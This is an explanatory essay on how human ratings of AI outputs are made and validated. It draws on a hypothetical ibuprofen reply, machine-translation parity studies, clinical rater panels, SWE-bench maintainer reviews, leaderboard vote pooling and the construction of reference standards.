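# Human ratings of AI outputs: their validity and the reference standards behind them

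## What a rating of an AI output is meant to measure

A human rating of an AI output is a person's judgement of an answer, summary, translation or other output, recorded in a form that can be counted, such as a score from 1 to 5, a choice between two outputs or a tick against a criterion. Developers use these ratings to compare models and to train new ones. Clinical researchers use them to argue that a system is or is not ready for patients. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) described a single overall human score as the de facto standard for judging open-ended text. But people who rate the same output can mean different things by "good", and this causes much of the difficulty in interpreting ratings.

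### One answer, three verdicts

In a hypothetical case, a 68-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she takes lisinopril and a diuretic for high blood pressure and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot replies that a short course is fine for most people, gives a daily maximum, suggests taking the tablets with food and tells her to see a doctor if the pain lasts more than ten days. She finds the reply clear and useful and gives it 5 out of 5. A physician gives it 3 because it doesn't warn her that taking ibuprofen with those two drugs can injure the kidneys. A panel of specialists then checks the reply against a treatment guideline under which patients on this combination should avoid ibuprofen altogether, and marks the reply wrong.

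The chatbot's reply is the *output*. The woman and the physician are *raters*, people who score or compare outputs. Measurement specialists call the quality that a rating is supposed to capture its *construct*. The woman was rating something like clarity and usefulness, and the physician was rating completeness. If the organisers of a study let the panel settle the matter, the panel is the *adjudicator* and its verdict is the *reference standard*, which the organisers treat as correct when they score the reply, the chatbot or even the other raters. A *reference answer* is a written example of a good reply, such as a pharmacist's version that opens with the kidney warning.

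A verdict treated as correct can still be wrong. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a study of chatbots for rheumatology patients, one reply stated that no JAK inhibitor had specific approval for a form of spinal arthritis. This matched the guideline the researchers had loaded into the chatbot, but the guideline was out of date. Guidance also varies by place. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) built 731 patient scenarios around points where the US and international editions of one clinical reference work differ, so a reply can be right by one edition and wrong by the other.

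The gap between patient and specialist also appears with real questions. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answer 150 questions that people had posted to an online health service. Four physicians answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each answer was accurate. The researchers combined the four verdicts into a label of high or low accuracy, and 44% of the answers were labelled low. Then 96 members of the public, who did not know where the answers came from, each read ten and said whether they were valid. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. (The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.) The 44% figure is out of date, because current models make far fewer errors than GPT-3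 did. The study's other finding still holds: lay raters barely distinguished between answers that physicians had rated differently. This may be partly because laypeople mean something different by "valid" than physicians mean by "accurate", and partly because the participants were only imagining themselves as the patient.

### Absolute ratings, pairwise choices and rubric checks

In an *absolute rating*, which clinical studies often use, the rater scores one output on a scale. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, a study on nerve pain in diabetes, used a five-point accuracy scale with a description for every point. A 3 meant a partially accurate reply with relevant omissions, and a 2 meant a substantially inaccurate one with important omissions or clinically relevant errors. The ibuprofen reply could get either score, depending on how serious the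 rater considered the missing warning. The researchers scored safety separately from accuracy, reasoning that an incomplete answer can still be safe and a largely correct one unsafe.

In a *pairwise choice*, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena use large numbers of visitors' choices to rank models. Developers also use such choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains one model to predict which output people will prefer and then trains another to score well on those predictions. A pairwise choice still needs a defined construct, because "better" can refer to different qualities. The annotators for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test set, answered five questions about each pair: which response completes the request, which is more human-like, which is more truthful, which is less harmful, and which is best overall.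 The same response need not win on all five. A pairwise choice also doesn't show how good either output is, because the rater picks a winner even when both are dangerous.

In a *rubric check*, the rater works through a list of criteria (the rubric) and marks each one as met or not met. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each HealthBench criterion carries positive or negative points. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese counterpart, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. An invented rubric for the ibuprofen reply shows the arithmetic.

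| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns of kidney injury with these two drugs | +5 | No |
| Uses plain language | +4 | Yes |
| States a daily maximum | +3 | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | +3 | Yes |

The reply earns 10 of 15 points, or 67%. Suppose the physician who wrote the rubric had added a fifth line, "Tells this patient that ibuprofen is fine", worth −8. The reply meets that criterion too, so its total would fall to 2 points and its score to 13%, even though neither the reply nor any rater's verdict had changed. The rule for combining the criteria matters as much as the criteria themselves. In HealthBench, strengths can offset weaknesses, as above, whereas *ClinConsensus* attaches 30 criteria to each case and gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of them.

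Rubrics make a judgement easier to inspect, but applying them still takes plenty of judgement. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

### Raters can agree and all be wrong

*Reliability* is how consistent ratings would be across raters or occasions. *Validity* is how well the evidence supports interpreting a rating as a measure of the intended construct. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow two questions to summarize these concepts: can the measurement be repeated, and is it right?

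Raters can agree with one another without measuring the concept they were meant to measure. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells a story about this from the older literature on content analysis. Researchers at UCLA wanted to sort television programmes into classes of violence and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of domestic mishaps, in the same class as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about a lawman. Few viewers would recognise that as a classification of violence. Kraus and Kroll conclude that no set of coding rules for a concept like violence can be exhaustive without departing from what ordinary people mean by the word.

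The same thing can happen to the ibuprofen reply. Ask a hundred patients how complete it is, and most will rate it highly, since a person who has never heard of the kidney risk cannot notice that the warning is missing. A simple model separates the two kinds of error. Write the rating by rater *i* as

x_i = T + b + e_i

where T is the score the reply deserves, b is an error that all the raters share and e_i is the rater's own random deviation. Jacobs and Wallach use the version without b for repeated measurements of a person's height. If the deviations are independent with standard deviation σ, the average of N ratings has a standard error of σ/√N. Now let T = 2, b = 2.5 and σ = 0.5. Four patients give an average near 4.5 with a standard error of 0.25. A hundred give an average near 4.5 with a standard error of 0.05. Adding raters shrinks e and leaves b where it was. Chehbouni, Haddou and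 colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, draw the line in the same place, with random error as a matter of reliability and systematic error as a matter of validity.

Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to mark whether outputs contained particular errors. Agreement was good, at 0.94 for whether the model had refused to answer and 0.64 for whether it had made a factual error, on a measure where 1 is perfect. In a follow-up experiment, the three researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each error type and compared their labels with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers had missed factual errors, and they missed more of them when the text was assertive. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they concede that their own labels were not strictly unbiased.

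Reliability also has to be established separately for each construct, even when the raters are the same. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians with ChatGPT on questions about medication. Its three evaluators, who differed in experience, agreed almost perfectly on which reply was better (0.943, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much less on whether a reply contained false information (0.486). The least experienced evaluator found errors in 46% of the chatbot's replies, the middle one in 33% and the expert in 56%. The 0.943 figure is therefore not evidence that these error counts are reliable.

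### Content, construct and criterion validity

Researchers classify the kinds of evidence for validity in different ways. Jacobs and Wallach treat them all as aspects of construct validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats them separately, which is more convenient here.

*Content validity* is the extent to which a rating covers the whole construct rather than only the part that is easy to score. To assess it for the ibuprofen reply, researchers would compare the rating form with a list, drawn up by pharmacists and patients together, of what a useful answer about medication has to contain. A form that covers only clarity would fail. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this failure by its established name, construct underrepresentation.

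*Construct validity*, in the narrower sense, is the extent to which ratings track the intended quality and not a related one. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides the evidence for it into convergent and discriminant. Convergent evidence would be that patients who rate a reply as useful can also say correctly, a minute later, which painkiller they should take. Discriminant evidence would be that ratings stay the same when an editor makes the reply longer or more confident without changing its substance. There is reason to doubt that they would, because Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between overall quality scores and how assertive the text sounded. A correlation of that size would be expected if raters were partly scoring tone, but good answers may also tend to be assertive, and the researchers could not determine the direction of influence.

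*Criterion validity* is how well ratings predict a separately measured outcome. The outcome may be available at the same time, such as a pharmacist's review of the woman's medicines that day, or only later, such as whether people who receive highly rated replies have fewer kidney injuries. Evidence about later outcomes is scarce because it requires follow-up, and it may not show the hoped-for benefit. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a randomised trial in primary care in which AI support improved the quality of treatment plans but produced no statistically significant reduction in treatment failure over the next 14 days.

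### A score as an inference

All three rest on a view of measurement that psychologists and political scientists have held for decades and computer scientists have taken up more recently. Nobody can observe usefulness directly, so people infer it from something they can observe, such as a tick on a form, by relying on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should state and test those assumptions before using the resulting number. In their most telling example, which involves no raters, some US health systems chose patients for extra care by predicting who would cost most, on the assumption that cost stands for need. Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, partly because they had less access to care, and in one such model they made up only 18% of those selected. The cost predictions may well have been accurate, but the inference from cost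 to need failed. On this view, a measurement can be more or less valid, and each use of it needs a supporting argument.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) treat the evaluation of generative AI as a social science problem and split the inference into four levels. For the ibuprofen reply, the top level, the *background concept*, is everything people might mean by a useful health answer. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition, such as "the reply enables a patient on these drugs to choose a safe painkiller". The *instrument* is the question on the form, the scale, the choice of raters and the rule for averaging. The *measurement* is the resulting score, 4.5. Patients can dispute the definition without knowing any statistics, while whether the form captures that definition is a separate and more technical question. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning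 researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Crowdworkers for two well-known tests of stereotyping in language models received only a loose definition of a stereotype, so they had to fall back on their own ideas, for instance about whether a true generalisation counts as one.

Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim rather than the instrument. They argue that the further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the stronger the evidence for it has to be. If patients rate a chatbot's reply as clear, the claim "Patients like this one found the reply clear" needs little more than a decent sample. "This chatbot gives safe advice about painkillers" goes well beyond those ratings and needs stronger evidence. This approach is more forgiving, because a rating that measures safety poorly may still support a modest claim about clarity, and it seems more practical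 for reading studies that others have already run.

Much everyday practice takes human judgement as the gold standard without arguing for it. *Testing the Testers* (2025), an assessment of platforms that test voice assistants, is unusually open about this. It recruited participants online and used their judgement as "the criterion standard" for the automated scores. Kraus and Kroll describe the most common way of producing such a standard from several raters, which is to keep the majority's label and discard the rest. Relying on human judgement makes sense if the construct is whether users find an answer clear, because users' own reports are about as close to that construct as a measure can get. Kraus and Kroll argue on similar grounds that models whose decisions end users must agree with should learn from those users' preferences.

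Treating human ratings as the standard becomes a problem when they measure accuracy or safety, because raters can be mistaken about both. Chehbouni and colleagues note that agreement between an automated score and human ratings is evidence only if someone has already validated the human ratings, and that researchers in text generation have often left their criteria undefined. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue that if medicine treats expert opinion as ground truth, it will struggle to recognise a system that outperforms the experts. They want evaluation to draw on real patients' outcomes after treatment. Wallach and colleagues respond to researchers who say they already check their measurements against labelled data, arguing that this tests validity only in a very narrow sense. Abstract concepts have no directly observable labels that everyone accepts, and the labels in common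 use may never have been validated themselves.

Anyone defending the 4.5 therefore has to defend the choice of judge, whether a patient, a physician or a panel, and the reference, if any, that the judge compares the reply to. They also have to defend how the reply is presented, including whether raters know that a chatbot wrote it and what else they see beside it, and the choice of scale, which limits the differences raters can express. Agreement between raters shows how much the score would change with different raters, and a statistical correction can adjust for raters who are consistently harsh or lenient. Finally, the defense has to address the outcome, including whether the woman with the sore back took the ibuprofen and what happened to her kidneys.

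## How the judge changes what counts as a good output

In the ibuprofen example, a patient, a physician and a panel reached three different verdicts on one reply. Researchers have also deliberately given identical outputs to different kinds of judge. When the verdicts differ, one judge may be better at spotting something both would care about, such as an error, or both may see the same things but value them differently. Training or clearer instructions can improve a judge's skill, but if the judges' values differ, the organisers have to decide whose values count.

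One way to find out would be to tell the judge what she missed and ask her to rate the answer again. If the woman with the sore back lowers her 5 after a pharmacist explains the kidney risk, she wanted the same thing as the physician but couldn't see that it was missing. If she keeps her 5 because she only wanted a quick answer and always checks with her pharmacist anyway, she and the physician want different things from a chatbot. Hardly any of the studies below included this step, so the reason for a disagreement usually has to be inferred from other evidence.

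### The claim that machine translation had reached human parity

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Bilingual crowdworkers read single Chinese sentences, each with one English translation, and scored the translation from 0 to 100. The average scores of the machine and human translations did not differ significantly, which was the researchers' definition of parity. This definition is generous, since a small or noisy study can easily miss a real difference. But the method followed the best practice of the time, set by WMT, the field's annual conference and competition.

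In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) took the same human and machine translations and changed the judges and what they saw. They had professional translators, with an average of 13.7 years of experience, compare the two unlabelled translations side by side and judge which expressed the meaning of the Chinese more adequately. On isolated sentences, the translators chose the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%, with ties making up the rest. On whole news articles, they chose the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%.

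Läubli and colleagues used a sign test, which drops ties and counts wins, to check whether such a gap could be due to chance. If translators had no preference, the human version would win about half of the n remaining comparisons, with a standard deviation of √n/2. For whole articles, n was 178, so the expected number of wins was 89, with a standard deviation of 6.7. The human version won 104, which is more than two standard deviations above the expected number. For sentences, n was 189 and the human version won 86, close to the expected 94.5. The evidence is somewhat weaker than these figures suggest, because the test treats every rating as independent even though four translators supplied all the article ratings and, after exclusions, only two supplied the sentence ratings.

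On isolated sentences, the professionals were no better than the crowdworkers at telling human translations from machine translations. They did better when they saw the sentences in context. In one article about an app, the human translator consistently called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine produced "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A translator who sees only one of these sentences cannot notice the inconsistency, whatever her skill or values. It is worth checking that judges had the same information before attributing a disagreement to the judges themselves.

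The result also depended on the question asked. Läubli and colleagues gave a second group of professionals only the English texts and asked which was better English. This group preferred the human translation even for isolated sentences, by 106 choices to 66.

In a follow-up, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of the judges' expertise more directly. Two professional translators and three non-experts ranked three translations of 299 Chinese sentences: the human one, Microsoft's and Google Translate's. All five judges could see the Chinese sentences immediately before and after each one. The researchers converted the rankings into scores with the TrueSkill rating method. The human translation scored highest with both groups, but its lead over Microsoft's was smaller among non-experts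 (0.38 points, not significant) than among professionals (1.05 points, significant).

The two groups differed in native language as well as expertise. All three non-experts, who were language-technology researchers rather than crowdworkers, were native speakers of Chinese, whereas one of the two professionals was a native speaker of English. In the 2018 paper, Läubli and colleagues had suggested that native speakers of the source language may be more lenient toward literal translations, which the machine tended to produce. Five raters are too few to separate that effect from the effect of translation skill.

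The result also depended on which human translation the machine's was compared with. Läubli and colleagues commissioned a second professional translation from another agency, which edited it heavily to make the English read well. On whole articles, translators judging meaning preferred this version to the machine's by 50% to 41%, which was not a significant difference. Translators judging the English preferred it by 61% to 18%. The choice of source texts mattered too. Half of the Chinese sentences in the original test had been translated from English, and on those the five raters showed no significant preference between human and machine.

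A count of errors is the best evidence that the dispute was mainly about skill. A bilingual member of the team, who didn't know where each translation came from, checked 150 sentences in the context of their articles. At least one error appeared in 118 of the machine's sentences, compared with 81 in the first human translation and 103 in the second. The second human translation left out part of the meaning in 62 sentences, and the first did so in 22. Professionals who saw enough of the text mostly preferred the translation with fewer errors. The count would be stronger evidence if more than one person had done it.

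### When a translator and a bilingual reader disagree

In 2019, WMT dropped source texts that were themselves translations and began presenting sentences in their original order, but it still used crowdworkers and machine-translation researchers as judges. New claims of human parity followed, along with one of superhuman performance. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) showed the translations to professional translators and to non-translators who were native speakers of the target language with an advanced command of the source language.

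For German to English, there were two human translations to compare with the machine's. The table gives the percentage of sentences on which each judge preferred the machine's translation, then the percentage on which they preferred the human one.

| Judge | Machine vs. WMT's reference translation | Machine vs. second human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Translator 1 | 40 vs. 39 | 34 vs. 46 |
| Translator 2 | 46 vs. 42 | 35 vs. 57 |
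| Non-translator | 59 vs. 22 | 66 vs. 19 |

In the right-hand column, both translators judged the machine output worse than the human translation, while the non-translator judged it far better. Both translators also preferred the second human translation to the reference, but the non-translator preferred the reference.

This reversal is among the starkest in the literature, but it rests on one person, who may represent bilingual readers in general or may just have unusual taste. The other two language pairs had more non-translators, and the differences were less dramatic. From English to Russian, both groups significantly preferred the human translation. From English to German, non-translators leaned towards the machine translation and translators very slightly towards the human one, but neither preference was significant. Toral concludes that people without translation training judge machine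 translation more leniently. An earlier comparison by Castilho and colleagues, covering eleven languages, had found the same of crowdworkers.

Toral ends by asking whether machine translation should count as equal to human translation if an experienced translator notices a difference but most users, who are not translators, do not. It seems reasonable to say yes for how pleasant a translation is to read. For accuracy the answer has to be no, because the typical user cannot read the original and would never learn that a sentence was missing, though they would probably mind if they knew.

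The systems in these experiments are long obsolete, so the results don't show how current models compare with translators. But the experiments changed how the field runs its evaluations. An English-to-Czech system beat the human reference under the old WMT procedure, but a year later, under the new one, human translators significantly outperformed it.

### Fiction and professional work

A story, unlike a translation, has no original to check against, so it is harder to say that one reader is mistaken when two disagree. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked several AI models and writers with graduate training in creative writing to imitate the styles of 50 well-known authors. Expert and lay readers then compared passages without knowing their source. When the models worked from a prompt alone, expert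 readers strongly preferred the human passages, with odds ratios for choosing the AI of 0.16 on style and 0.13 on quality, where 1 would mean no preference. Lay readers did not share this preference.

The researchers then fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, and the experts came to prefer the AI's writing, with odds ratios rising to 8.16 on style and 1.87 on quality. Lay readers also preferred it. The experts had evidently been reacting to something in the earlier prose, not to machine authorship itself. A judge's skill is hard to separate from their values here. Someone who has read thousands of stories will recognise a stock phrase sooner than someone who has read fifty, but whether the phrase spoils the story is a matter of taste, and the less experienced reader may be happy with it.

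Experts also disagree with one another. For GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work, such as legal briefs and engineering plans. Other professionals in the same occupation compared an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which, and they agreed with one another about 71% of the time. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

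Since these judges had comparable training, differences in skill can explain only some of the other 29%. Carelessness and differing priorities probably explain some of it too. OpenAI found that Claude did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, so judges who care more about appearance will rank the two models differently from those who care more about accuracy. GDPval also leaves out the judgment of the person who would have received the work. For example, a lawyer may consider a brief sound when the client wanted a shorter one.

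### Tests and maintainers

Programming benchmarks commonly use software to judge outputs. SWE-bench Verified gives an AI agent a real problem from an open-source project and counts its patch (a proposed change to the code) as correct if it passes the project's tests. In the projects themselves, maintainers read the code before deciding whether to merge a patch.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human reviewers' verdicts. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large software projects. Its success rate on the maintainers' tests was 38% (±19 percentage points). Researchers then reviewed some of the patches by hand, looking for missing documentation, bad formatting and code that was verbose or hard to maintain. They counted a patch as ready to merge only if it had none of these faults, and none of the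 patches they reviewed met that standard.

In the second comparison, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review.)

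Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so some rejections would have happened whoever wrote the code. To allow for this, METR also had them review human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and used the acceptance rate for those as a baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that maintainers accept 70 of 100 such patches and 35 of 100 AI patches that pass the tests. The AI's adjusted acceptance rate is then 35/70, or 50%.

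The reasons for rejection point to both kinds of disagreement. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, a summary of the study, lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of core functionality. Code quality is a matter of values, in the sense that maintainers care about it and the tests don't cover it. The other two are faults that the tests should have caught. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests may also reject a solution that is different but just as good, because developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change.

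The result shows that a test score of 60% does not mean maintainers would accept 60% of the patches as they stand. METR cautions that it does not show that agents cannot write acceptable code, because the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would get comments from the maintainer and try again. The maintainers' view carries particular weight because they are both experts, who can see that a piece of code is brittle, and users, who will have to repair it.

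### Preference against coverage

In the TREC 2026 evaluation, people's overall preferences and a checklist favoured different systems. TREC is a long-running series of search technology tests organised by NIST, the US standards institute. In one 2026 task, systems searched a large collection of web documents and wrote reports of up to 1,024 words with citations. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems the team entered for human comparison, one built on the open-weight model GLM-5 and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

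For the first batch of 17 topics, assessors compared whole reports side by side. They favoured the GLM-5 system on 13 topics, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006). The organisers also used another AI model to check how many items in each topic's rubric each report fully supported. On this measure the GPT-5.6 system scored higher, covering 89% of the items to the GLM-5 system's 82%. On a topic about school safety, the GLM-5 report covered only a third of the items but won 13 of its 14 comparisons. The GPT-5.6 report covered 83% but won only six, with two ties.

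In the second batch, of 25 topics, the assessors used source documents to list the facts a good report should contain before they compared reports. This time they leaned towards the GPT-5.6 system, which also had the better coverage, but the difference between the two systems was not statistically significant (p = 0.110). The experiment can't show whether listing the facts first made the assessors judge more like the rubric, because the topics changed as well as the procedure.

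The difference in the first batch seems to reflect priorities more than skill, since a coverage score doesn't measure how easy a report is to read. Zendel and colleagues tested this explanation and found only partial support. A standard formula put the GLM-5 reports at a reading level of about grade 16 and the GPT-5.6 reports at about grade 22, and the GLM-5 report was easier to read on all 17 topics. But the assessors did not prefer it more strongly on topics where the readability gap was wider. Tone, structure or the handling of uncertainty could also have influenced them.

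### Who judges health answers

In health research, the judge is nearly always a clinician. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated AI answers to health questions or similar outputs, in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*. (By "reliability" they mean how far one can trust the model, not how consistent the raters are.) In 51 studies, every rater was a clinician from the same specialty. Another five used clinicians from several specialties. Only nine mixed clinicians with other people, such as patients, students or researchers, and all nine dealt with public health rather than clinical care. At least 22 studies used only one or two raters.

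Clinicians are a sensible choice for judging whether an answer agrees with a guideline, but less so for judging whether laypeople will understand it. Matching the review's list of what each study rated to its list of raters shows that 27 studies assessed how understandable the answers were. Of these, 20 used only clinicians, five used mixed panels, and two did not describe their raters clearly enough to tell. A physician who rates an answer as easy to follow is predicting how well laypeople will understand it. That prediction may be accurate, but it needs to be checked with laypeople.

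Judges may also differ in local knowledge. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared six Rwandan clinicians with five AI judges. All of them rated answers from AI models and other local clinicians to 524 questions from Rwandan community health workers, using the same eleven criteria and a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the clinicians, with expected scores within 0.2 points of theirs on four criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient than the clinicians on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was harsher on eight.

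The AI judges and the clinicians differed most on demographic bias, for instance by age, sex or ethnicity. The AI judges gave almost every answer a perfect mark, whereas the clinicians found bias in some of them. Williams and colleagues treat this as a failure of the AI judges, which seems likely, since the clinicians know the patients and the setting. But nobody adjudicated those cases independently, and the researchers question whether agreement with clinicians is a good proxy for quality. The clinicians had a leaning too, as their odds of giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as high when a fellow clinician had written the answer. This seems hard to reconcile with an earlier report on the same project, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, in which two AI models had the best average scores, at about 4.5 out of 5.

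The design came close to separating skill from values. Two clinicians rated each answer independently, then discussed any scores more than one point apart, guided by a third clinician. If one of them had changed a score after hearing about an overlooked drug interaction, the disagreement would have reflected a difference in skill. But the researchers kept no record of how scores changed, so only the agreed ratings remain. The community health workers who had asked the questions did not rate the answers.

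Experts and laypeople can agree on which outputs are better. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries* compared answers that health workers in Nigeria wrote to patients with and without ChatGPT's help. Reviewers without clinical training preferred the answers written with ChatGPT's help, which the study also found to be more accurate overall.

### What a pooled leaderboard leaves out

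Public leaderboards accept votes from anyone. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes cast on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) between April and July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI, which suggests that developers were heavily overrepresented among the voters.

A pooled score depends on this mix. In an invented example, suppose programmers prefer model A to model B 70% of the time and everyone else prefers A 45% of the time. If programmers cast a share w of the votes, A's overall win rate is

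0.70w + 0.45(1 − w)

With w = 0.3 this comes to 52.5%, and A ranks first. With w = 0.1 and the same votes, it falls to 47.5%, and B ranks first.

Jung and colleagues found similar shifts between types of prompt. Rankings for questions about home maintenance or applied engineering were nearly the same as the overall ranking, with rank correlations above 0.93, where 1 means identical order. For data processing and analysis the correlation was only 0.60, so the overall ranking would have been a poor guide for someone choosing a model to clean spreadsheets. None of the eight Claude models in the data reached the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics.

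Some votes reflected voters' limited skill. The researchers selected math prompts with a definite answer and used two AI models to check the responses. When one response was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time, and their errors often involved intricate calculations such as discounts and taxes. Other votes seem nearly arbitrary. When the prompt was only a greeting, voters still picked a winner 79% of the time, although the responses often hardly differed.

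Responses to contested political and historical questions may contain no error for a judge to find. Jung and colleagues looked at 81 votes between a response that took a side and one that set out several views. The one-sided response won 54% of them, which is compatible with an even split. Voters could have had no preference, or two groups could each have rewarded the response they agreed with. The analysis can't distinguish these explanations because it divides the votes by prompt and not by voter. To learn whether developers and teachers, or people in different countries, rank the models differently, the organisers would need to ask voters about themselves.

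### Experts, users or separate results

The case for experts is strongest where the person harmed by a mistake can't see it, as with the missing kidney warning or a sentence dropped from a translation. Toral recommends professional translators because they judge machine output less leniently than bilingual readers without translation training, and because they agree with one another more. Agreement is the weaker reason, since raters can agree and all be wrong. Experts are also expensive, which helps explain why expert panels tend to be small. The Rwandan clinicians, for example, received about $9 for each answer they rated. A small panel can easily mistake its own habits for professional standards.

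Users are better judges than experts when a rating is meant to measure the users' own experience. If a patient says she didn't understand a reply, a panel of physicians can't overrule her. Users also know things about their circumstances that experts have to guess, such as whether they can afford a recommended treatment or how much detail they want. But their ratings are poor evidence that a chatbot's advice is safe.

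Averaging ratings across the two groups tends to hide disagreements that a decision-maker needs to know about. Suppose patients give one reply a 5 and specialists give it a 1, while both groups give a second reply a 3. Both replies average 3, but the first is persuasive and dangerous, while the second is mediocre. Reporting each group's ratings separately makes this difference obvious. Developers can then tell the patients what the specialists saw. If the patients lower their rating, the developers should fix the content. If they don't, the two groups have conflicting priorities that the developers need to settle.

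Reporting each group's ratings separately has drawbacks. Each group needs enough raters to give a stable figure, and a buyer who wants one ranking will still have to combine the groups. The method of combining them can at least reflect the construct being measured. A hospital might first require specialists to pass a chatbot's answers as safe, then choose among the safe systems by patients' ratings. Giving specialists a veto is a value judgement that some patients would dispute, but an explicit rule at least lets them see it and argue with it. Jung and colleagues took a similar approach to leaderboards, building a tool that lets people choose the types of prompt that matter to them and set the weights themselves.

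## How a reference standard is made and how it moves the score

Suppose the panel in the ibuprofen example has three specialists, who first judge the chatbot's reply separately. Two find it acceptable, though incomplete. The third remembers the guideline and calls the reply wrong. The organisers need a single verdict, and how they reach it can determine whether the chatbot passes.

### From several opinions to one verdict

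The cheapest method is to ask a single expert. Any disagreement among experts then goes undetected, and the chatbot's score depends on which expert was available.

In a *majority vote*, three or more experts judge independently and the organisers keep the most common verdict. The ibuprofen reply passes by two votes to one. Voting removes mistakes that only one expert makes, but if most of the panel overlook the same thing, they outvote the person who noticed it.

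In *senior arbitration*, two experts judge each case independently, and a more senior colleague decides the cases on which they disagree. The difficult cases therefore rest on one person's opinion, as they would with a single expert. The senior colleague never sees the cases on which the first two agree, so errors they share go uncorrected.

In *discussion to consensus*, the experts judge independently and then talk over their differences until they all accept one verdict. The specialist who remembers the guideline can show it to the other two, and the reply probably fails. One expert can overturn a majority this way by giving a good reason, but also by being confident or senior. Discussion also takes far more of the experts' time.

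Organisers can also wait for a *later outcome*. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, allows clinical follow-up as part of a reference standard in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). Follow-up can settle a disagreement without choosing one person's opinion over another's. It suits diagnoses best. For example, a later scan may reveal a fracture that two of three radiologists had denied. It suits advice less well, because many people take a risky combination of drugs and come to no harm. One patient's healthy kidneys wouldn't show that the chatbot's reply was sound, so researchers would have to compare outcomes across many patients.

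### Three retina specialists before and after discussion

The classic comparison of these methods comes from screening for diabetic eye disease. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and graders sort retinal photographs into five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Screening programmes commonly refer patients graded moderate or worse. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues at Google (2017) had three retina specialists independently grade 1,813 usable photographs. The specialists then met and discussed every photograph they had graded differently until they agreed.

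After discussion, the specialists agreed that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Individually, they had identified between 74.4% and 82.1% of these, and their majority vote had identified 88.1%. The majority had missed 25, grading 22 of them as showing no disease. False alarms were rare, with each specialist correctly grading about 99% of the photographs outside the 210 as below moderate. Across all five grades, discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs, raising it on 97 of them.

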